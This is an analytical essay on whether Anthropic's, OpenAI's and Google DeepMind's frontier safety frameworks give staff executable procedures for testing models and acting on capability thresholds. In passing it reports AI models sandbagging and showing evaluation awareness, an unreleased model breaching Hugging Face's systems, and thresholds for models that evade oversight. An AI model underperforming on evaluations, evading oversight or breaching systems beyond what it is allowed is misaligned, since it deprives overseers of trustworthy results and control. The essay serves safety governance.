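# Can AI companies' frontier safety frameworks be carried out by the staff who must apply them?

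## What the frameworks are, and what makes a procedure executable

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a test comes out badly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies published the first frameworks in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have one, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since added legal requirements, which Anthropic and OpenAI address in separate documents.

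A framework protects people only if particular employees can act on it. They have to notice that a model needs testing, read the results, and may have to stop a project that colleagues have worked on for months. Whether the published texts tell them enough to do this is a narrower question than whether the policies are wise.

### The if-then structure

The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain protective steps. The dangerous ability is called the capability threshold, and the protective steps are called safeguards. Safeguards include filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

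OpenAI's entry on cybersecurity, for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

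When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

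Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, publicly committed the whole company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic loosened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, for reasons to do with its competitors. For each threshold, a table in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and what the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally. Staff therefore have to check which column a sentence is in before treating it as an instruction.

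### The current documents

The three most prominent frameworks stood as follows at the start of December 2026. Most of the dates come from the version histories on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) and from Google DeepMind's equivalent page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Framework | First version | Current version | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds |
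| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels and Tracked Capability Levels |

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three current texts, and OpenAI is replacing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra showed signs of Critical cyber ability. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for those two models (the report a company publishes on a model's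 test results and safeguards), in which OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with the new laws. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the latest revision, in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its account of the framework to introduce Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. The same revision raises the security standard for misuse risks, with added defences against insiders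 and well-funded criminals.

Anthropic changes its text most often, with five versions issued between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A further policy, on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anyone who uses these documents as working instructions needs to know which version is in force at the time.

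### Two purposes

A framework is meant to make people inside the company prepare in time. Protections against a dangerous model take months to build and need help from departments with other priorities. If the company has said publicly that a model of a certain ability calls for a certain protection, those departments have a reason to start before the model exists, and the leadership has a reason to fund the work. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy. Much of the pressure comes from the embarrassment of falling short of a standard the company wrote itself, so it doesn't depend on the promise being unbreakable.

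The frameworks' other purpose is to reassure people outside the companies. OpenAI's has a chapter on building trust, and the company commits to showing outsiders that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic publishes periodic assessments of the danger from its models, called Risk Reports, and aims to have independent reviewers examine the reports. Governments, customers and the public cannot watch the tests, so they need a framework precise enough to compare with what the company later does.

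These two jobs make different demands on the wording. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay improved the tests by giving staff time to draw out the model's abilities more fully. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse came to light because the rule set a specific deadline, but meeting that deadline would have pushed staff towards worse testing. A looser rule, such as "test regularly", would have avoided that pressure, but nobody could have told whether the company followed it.

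A vague framework can still influence a company for the better. But employees cannot use it to decide what to do in a specific situation, and it gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

### Two kinds of user

The teams that evaluate models and prepare their release do most of the work under a framework. They have days or weeks, so they can rerun a test, call in an expert, write up the evidence and wait for a committee to meet. OpenAI worked at this speed when it handled Astra in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes several days of evaluations and expert assessments, after which the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

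An on-call engineer must answer urgent alerts at any hour and has only minutes to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, has a rule for this. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

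OpenAI published that rule in a blog post sixteen months after the Preparedness Framework. It is reasonable to keep paging instructions out of a published policy that a company revises about once a year. They change whenever the monitoring software changes, and they could help an attacker. Other documents can cover incident procedures. For example, the contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on critical safety incidents, with headings for detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting.

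A framework written for the evaluation team therefore need not help an engineer who is handling an incident at three in the morning. It fails the engineer if no other document explains what to do, or if it gets in the way, for example by reserving for a committee a decision that the engineer must make before any committee could meet. Outsiders cannot check whether another document exists, because companies do not publish their runbooks, the step-by-step instructions that staff follow in an incident. A company may therefore have a procedure that its published framework does not mention.

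### Six questions

A procedure is executable if the person holding it can carry it out without inventing a missing part. Six questions find the missing parts.

1. **Is the trigger observable?** Staff must be able to notice the event that sets the procedure going.
2. **Is the measurement defined?** Two competent people who examine the same model should reach the same answer.
3. **Who decides, and who stands in?** Decision-makers go on holiday, fall ill and sleep.
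4. **What is the action?** "Stop the training run" is an action. "Take appropriate measures" is a wish.
5. **What is the deadline?** It needs a starting point that somebody records.
6. **What happens by default if nobody can decide?** The evidence may stay mixed, or the people in charge may disagree, while the model keeps running.

The default deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a strong one makes up for weakness elsewhere. A vague measurement makes work less safe if the work continues until someone stops it, but causes delay instead if the work stops until someone clears it.

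### A nuclear plant's diesel generator

Other industries have written procedures that cover all six. A US nuclear plant runs under technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, publishes standard versions for the main reactor designs, and each plant adapts the one for its reactor. An entry begins with a "limiting condition for operation", which must hold while the reactor runs. The entry then lists the ways the plant can depart from that condition, each with a required action and a completion time.

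The entry on electrical power in the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors is typical. A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even when the grid fails, so the limiting condition requires two connections to the grid and two emergency diesel generators, all in working order. A reactor with one diesel that will not start does not meet this condition.

The crew will find out that a diesel has failed because the specifications require them to start each one regularly, normally every 31 days. They read the instruments to check that it settles within a stated range of voltage and frequency, and a diesel that fails this test fails the limiting condition. The shift supervisor commands the control room and, when leaving it, must hand command to someone else with a senior operator's licence. Each required action has a deadline. The crew must check the grid connections within one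 hour and repeat the check every eight hours. They must establish within about a day that the other diesel does not share the fault. They must repair the broken diesel within 72 hours of discovering the failure, although the regulator has allowed some plants longer.

If the 72 hours run out, the reactor must be in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped, within six hours and in cold shutdown within 36. In situations that no entry covers, a general rule requires the crew to begin preparing for shutdown within an hour. The crew doesn't have to argue for a shutdown in either case, because the rules already require it.

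Even the technical specifications require some judgement. A diesel generator that starts properly but leaks oil may or may not be "operable", and an engineer has to decide which. The specifications also help little in the first minutes of an accident, when automatic systems stop the reactor and the crew turns to separate emergency procedures. No one regards that as a defect in the specifications, and it should not count as one in an AI company's framework.

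### Why AI risk is harder to write down this way

Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. A new AI model lacks the known purpose and decades of operating records that a diesel generator has, and the harm in question may never have happened.

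Many thresholds also depend on a comparison with a world that nobody can observe. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81, and "double the rate" means roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

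The arithmetic is clear enough, but to apply it staff must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and more computers. Anthropic also had to clarify the definition. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean progress in either the abilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the abilities.

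Well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold in a way that engineers reading the same voltmeter would not. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

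More precise definitions tend to be ones that staff can confirm only after the fact. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Staff could measure this, but by the time they confirmed it, the danger would have existed for months. OpenAI also uses an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is far more open to interpretation.

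Unlike a diesel engine, an AI model may perform differently under evaluation than in real conditions. OpenAI lists a model's ability and tendency to do this, which it calls "sandbagging", among the problems it is still researching. Its November system card reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous Astra, as Mowshowitz notes. The remedy is also less certain for an AI company. Reactor crews know how to reach a safe state and rehearse it, but a company that halts development still holds a trained model that someone could steal or misuse.

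A company can still make a procedure executable by choosing a trigger that is easier to see. OpenAI acted on Astra once it could no longer rule out the Critical threshold, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed it. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of that judgment.

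## Working out which models must be tested, and when

Before staff can test a model against a threshold, someone has to decide whether it needs testing. A company's new flagship clearly does, but the decision is harder for an update to a recent model, a smaller copy of it, or a version that only the company's own researchers use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind at first used numerical criteria to decide such cases, but their current frameworks, like OpenAI's, leave most of them to judgment.

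### Counting effective compute

Until February 2026, Anthropic's staff first did a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at their own discretion. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

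Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a poor guide to ability alone, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for both the number of operations and the methods. A new model has K times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on the relevant tests as the older one would have with K times the training compute.

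Suppose that, with the older model's methods, each doubling of compute adds three points to a combined score on coding and science tests. The new model scores seven points higher, which is worth about 2.3 doublings (7 ÷ 3), or roughly five times the effective compute (2^2.3 ≈ 5). It makes no difference whether the company used five times the computation, or twice the computation with methods two and a half times as efficient. The increase is more than fourfold, so a full assessment is due. A gain of five points would have meant only about 3.2 times the effective compute, and staff could have waited until the six months were up.

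The result is less certain than the calculation makes it look, because it depends on which tests go into the score and how staff weight them. Anthropic itself called the measurement an open research question. The measure also applied to pretrained models, which have completed only the first, general stage of training, while much progress now comes from later stages. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training as before. Anthropic had no metric for improvements of that kind, so it relied on the six-month limit, which was crude but easy to apply.

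In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about two to two and a half times as large. It planned to design its "early warning evaluations" so that a model would trigger them while still that same interval, a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning, short of a Critical Capability Level. Without that margin, a model could cross the level between two rounds of testing.

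### Anthropic's current rule

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sets a schedule for publishing risk analyses, which indirectly determines when models must be tested. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model the report covers. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

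If all seven of the example model's points came from coding while its biology scores stayed flat, one evaluator could reasonably call it significantly more capable, because coding ability bears on automated research. Another could say it does the same things as its predecessor slightly better. The old rule would have settled the disagreement, but under the new one the decision falls to whoever has authority to interpret the policy.

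The answer may matter less than this suggests, because Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and a card that analysed the relevant risks could presumably serve as the separate analysis. Otherwise the analysis might have to wait for a Risk Report, which describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest allowed, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. A model released on 16 July could therefore go about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it.

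Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a model in internal use if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those the company has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from when Anthropic determines that it has such a model, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If researchers start using a model on 1 March and the company reaches its conclusion on 1 May, publication on 31 May is on time, after three months of use. A deadline counted from the first day of internal use would be much easier for staff to follow and for an auditor to check.

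Version 3.4 also has no target for how long testing should take. Under the old rule, Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. Anthropic may still have an internal target.

### Tests tied to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require testing at set intervals. Models covered by the framework must go through automated tests before deployment, so the launch date sets the deadline, and the difficulty is in deciding which models are covered. OpenAI promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates models in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The guidance on which models are covered is a general definition with four examples.

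By the definition, OpenAI covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal record of the protections for a deployment and how well they work.) The examples are:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially extends the frontier of capability;
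- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

The definition and the first example can give different answers. Suppose a new frontier model might reach the High threshold in biology, and OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report for that risk. The team could conclude from the definition that the framework doesn't apply, although it does apply under the example. The safer reading is that every frontier release needs the tests. OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group, its internal panel of reviewers, the final say in ambiguous cases, which helps staff as long as someone notices the ambiguity and asks.

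The fourth example has a different problem. A team cannot know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it has run some tests on it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly closes this gap by describing "lighter-touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the formal report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, their abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. An evaluation team would need the lighter-touch tests, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

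Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the sixfold and three-month figures with events that trigger testing. Staff must fully assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, unless the release is low-risk, for instance to a small group of trusted testers, and the responsible governance body accepts the risk. For later versions, staff run a shorter check, typically when a round of post-training ends. They look at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may add a lighter form of the early warning tests. They must repeat the full assessment if the version has meaningful new abilities or material gains in performance and Google believes that these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

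This is the most usable of the three current triggers because an engineer can see when a post-training run ends, and the team can run the short check before it has to make a judgment. What counts as "material" is still undecided.

Dropping the numbers also made Google's alert thresholds harder to set. The thresholds are still meant to trigger an alert before a model can reach a Critical Capability Level between assessments, but the framework no longer states how far apart the assessments are, so the people who set a threshold have to guess how much progress it must allow for. Google does say that it may test more often, or move the thresholds, if models progress faster than the thresholds allow for.

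### Fine-tuned versions

Google counts all versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, so a fine-tuned version gets the shorter check. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This saves a lot of work and is sensible for a version that has only learned a new tone of voice. But OpenAI applies the same rule when the parent model fell just short of High, which is riskier because a modest gain could push the new version over the threshold.

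Anthropic's old calendar rule handled the slow accumulation of small updates well. Ten updates, none of them notable alone, would still have led to a full assessment after six months. In version 3.4, the nearest equivalent is the regular Risk Report.

Evaluators also fine-tune models to find out what a determined attacker could get from them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse being assessed. The 2025 text calls for a version that rarely refuses, which "may require a separate model variant", and mentions further fine-tuning for models whose weights the company will release. A team working from the newer text can prepare fewer versions and finish sooner.

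### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, especially if it writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor. Anthropic's old rule covered this case almost by accident, because staff had to track effective compute during pretraining, and a large enough jump would have required a full assessment even if the model was never released.

OpenAI includes "significant agents deployed only internally" among the models it must test if they substantially extend the frontier. It can also choose to assess a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI evaluated Astra before its release.

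Google's text is weakest here. It requires a governance review before a model that has reached the relevant capability level is put to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. But the only full assessment with a fixed time comes before the first *external* deployment, so a team could put a model to high-risk internal use without knowing that it needed the review. Google says that it applies its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, and its internal practice may well be stricter, but an engineer with only the published framework would not know when to begin the assessment.

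### Late tests, short tests and missing reports

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 is the best-documented failure of a testing schedule. Staff knew a round of testing was due, although Anthropic admitted that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous. More seriously, the same review showed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look weaker than it is.

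In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Three months was evidently too short for the work, and extending the interval to six was reasonable, but that doesn't mean the policy should stop specifying an interval.

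At OpenAI, the complaint was that testers had too little time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the process faster.

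That answer is partly convincing, because an automated test can run overnight, but it is less convincing for the slow parts of the work. A tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. A few days of testing can be enough to raise concern, as with Astra, but finding nothing in that time is weak evidence that a model has no dangerous abilities.

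None of this clearly broke OpenAI's current rule, which requires tests before deployment but sets no minimum time for them. OpenAI published that rule days after the Financial Times report. In it, the company embraced automated evaluations that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional deeper studies. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report on the new text, mentioned accusations that the company had lowered its safety standards and described growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. If an evaluation manager needs three more weeks for testing, nothing in the framework entitles the team to that time.

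The day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may still have run the tests without publishing a report, but the episode shows why the meaning of "frontier" matters. The 2025 framework uses the word in its first example of a covered deployment and never defines it, so a product team that wants to launch soon has a reason to read it narrowly.

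Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been "experimental". Under its current framework, staff could decide more easily whether such a release needed testing, because the low-risk exception covers only small, private releases for particular groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to paying subscribers from the start. The framework still sets no deadline for a public report, although some legal duties to publish now apply.

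## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

After testing, someone has to decide whether the evaluation team's scores put the model past a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ultimately leave that decision to judgment, because a test score is several steps removed from the event the company fears.

### From a feared attack to a test score

The process begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In one of OpenAI's threat models, people without state backing carry out an attack with a known biological or chemical agent, which few of them could make today. OpenAI therefore counts an AI model as reaching its High capability threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon.

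No company can directly test whether a model would help novices build weapons, since it cannot ask them to try and count the successes. Staff instead use proxy tests, which are safe tasks that resemble part of the dangerous one. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials over the internet.

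OpenAI sets a cut-off score for each automated test in advance, called an "indicative threshold". A model that reaches this score may have reached the capability threshold. The framework does not include the scores. The team reports the test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report and notes anything that should affect how the group interprets them. If the results are below the cut-offs, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. It can also decide that the model has crossed it, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as laboratory studies or having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

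An evaluator could follow this procedure up to handing in the report, but the instructions give less detail about what happens next. OpenAI does not say how many cut-offs a model must pass before the group should worry, how to weigh a bad score against a reassuring expert, or what to do if the deep dive is inconclusive too. The group's decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

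### What a score can rule out

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a model that passes them does not necessarily have it.

A weapon requires success at all five stages, so a low success rate at one stage is enough to show that the overall rate is low, but high rates at every stage don't establish that it is high. If a novice with the model's help has a 5% chance of getting through formulation, the chance of completing all five stages is at most 5%, however good the model is at the other four. If the chance is 80% at every stage and the stages are independent, the novice completes all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If the stages aren't independent, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the same attempts fail at every stage, and 0% if no attempt fails at more than one stage, because the five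 failure rates of 20% then add up to 100%.

High scores are even weaker evidence that a model has crossed a threshold when they come from written questions, as many do. A model can describe a laboratory procedure correctly without being able to guide a beginner through it.

Staff can use a low score to rule out an ability only if the score is for a stage that the attacker could not manage without the model. If the model lacks knowledge that is in every textbook, the attacker can get it elsewhere. Staff must also have drawn out everything the model can do. OpenAI tells its evaluators to use the version that rarely refuses, the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

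Low scores are weak reassurance if they are only lower bounds. A lower bound of 30% means that the model can do at least that well, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound. The only remedy is to set the cut-off well below the point of danger, and nobody knows exactly how far below. For a model that underperforms on purpose, OpenAI asks for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without holding back. It leaves evaluators to work out how to calculate that bound.

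### When nobody can rule it out

As models improve, they stop scoring low enough on tests to show that they are below a threshold. A company can then make a precautionary designation, treating a model as past the threshold because testing cannot rule it out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers virology tasks, red-teaming by experts and trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so in May 2025 it released the model under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its package of stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks when it designated Astra as Critical.

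This is the most useful part of the frameworks for the staff who apply them, because they can use it to reach a decision when the evidence is mixed. It also gives companies a reason to test well, because a careful test can clear a harmless model that a crude one would not. The drawback is that the safeguards needlessly block questions from some legitimate users, such as biologists.

It is less clear that this practice is a rule. OpenAI describes it as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", and the Preparedness Framework has no instruction to do it. An evaluation manager could still cite it as a precedent. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was firmer. It required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and failing to make that case had consequences. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes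 it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and if Anthropic is unsure, it can comply by explaining that it is unsure.

One of Google's thresholds, the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, covers models that understand their surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because doubt about that risk is enough to meet the definition, staff don't need a separate rule for uncertainty.

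### Three companies' wording for one danger

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, so their wording is easy to compare. Anthropic has two, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. Google's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

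| Threshold | Published wording | What a tester could measure | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Whether science graduates do better on safe stand-in tasks with the model | "Significantly"; whether the weapon has "serious potential" for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | How the model compares with specialists on set problems | Whether it could replace a specialist through a whole project |
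| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | The gain over a group limited to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful"; whether the gain carries over to a real weapon |
| OpenAI, Critical | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a full production cycle "without human intervention" | Whether a model connected to equipment completes a harmless version alone | "Highly dangerous"; how new a threat must be to count as novel |
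| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Performance in the scenarios with and without AI | How much harm would follow in the world |

The descriptions of people are the most usable part of a threshold, because a tester could recruit people who fit them. For CB-2, Anthropic specifies a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes, and a model that would replace the expertise of hundreds of specialists.

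None of the three companies has put a figure in its framework for how large a gain is "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose that 10% of a control group completes a stand-in task and 25% of the group with the model does. Two competent evaluators could agree that the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, to two and a half times the control group's rate, and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

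Google's wording comes closest to what matters, which is expected harm, but it is also the hardest to test. Expected harm depends on how many groups would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. If ten groups tried in a decade and the model raised each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%, it would add 0.2 successful attacks on average. With a hundred groups, it would add two. The test result would be the same in both cases, so an intelligence analyst would have to estimate the number of groups.

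The companies also measure the gain from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a starting point. A fixed starting point is a good idea because if staff compared each model with whatever was already on the market, each would look like a small step up and none might ever count as meaningful help. But it gets harder every year to find volunteers who haven't learned anything from AI.

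### Google's early warning

Google uses alert thresholds to deal with uncertainty. These may draw on test scores, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with help from experts as needed. They then draw up a response plan, which will usually centre on safeguards.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold is meant to give early warning, so Google could take these steps without first settling whether the model was already dangerous.

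An alert has weaker consequences than a precautionary designation, though, because it only requires Google to examine the model more closely and make a plan. If staff find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a team with a launch date change the threshold after the model has crossed it. Google's framework does not specify who must approve the change.

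### How soon anyone could see progress double

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, an 81-fold gain in a year instead of the normal 9-fold, looks more like an engineering specification. But staff would want to know well before the year ended whether a model had crossed it.

At the normal rate, effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold in three months and 3-fold in six. At double that rate, it would grow 3-fold in three months and 9-fold in six, because the gains multiply. If staff can estimate effective compute to within a factor of two, which is probably optimistic, a measured 3-fold gain after three months could mean a true gain of 1.5-fold to 6-fold, a range that includes normal progress. A measured 9-fold gain after six months could mean a true gain of 4.5-fold to 18-fold, which is more than the 3-fold gain expected at the normal rate. On these assumptions, the company would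 need about half a year to be confident that the rate had doubled.

The company would then have to compare the result with the right baseline. Anthropic's threshold is twice both the rate it would have expected and the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Staff must also judge what part automation played and whether the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so staff can decide sooner by using a forecast, though a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement.

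In July 2026, Anthropic settled a case that had caused confusion. Suppose progress would have slowed from a 9-fold to a 3-fold gain a year without AI, but AI's help kept it at 9-fold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to progress without AI, since two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, but the overall rate would be no higher than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration and a steady trend may continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research without the threshold being crossed.

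Only the company has the records to make these estimates. In a related argument about its own research thresholds, Google says that its experience of using the models is good evidence of what they can do, because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does. An outside reviewer sees much less. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. METR tried to assess whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would now do so, and stated that it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold.

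METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before they appeared with the model's release. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, though it was somewhat uncertain, and referred readers to a separate assessment for which it had seen far more internal information.

In assessing Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that its internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The policy lets staff judge whether a doubling is "sustained" either by waiting to see if it lasts or by relying on a forecast. Staff who wait will confirm it months later than those who rely on a forecast.

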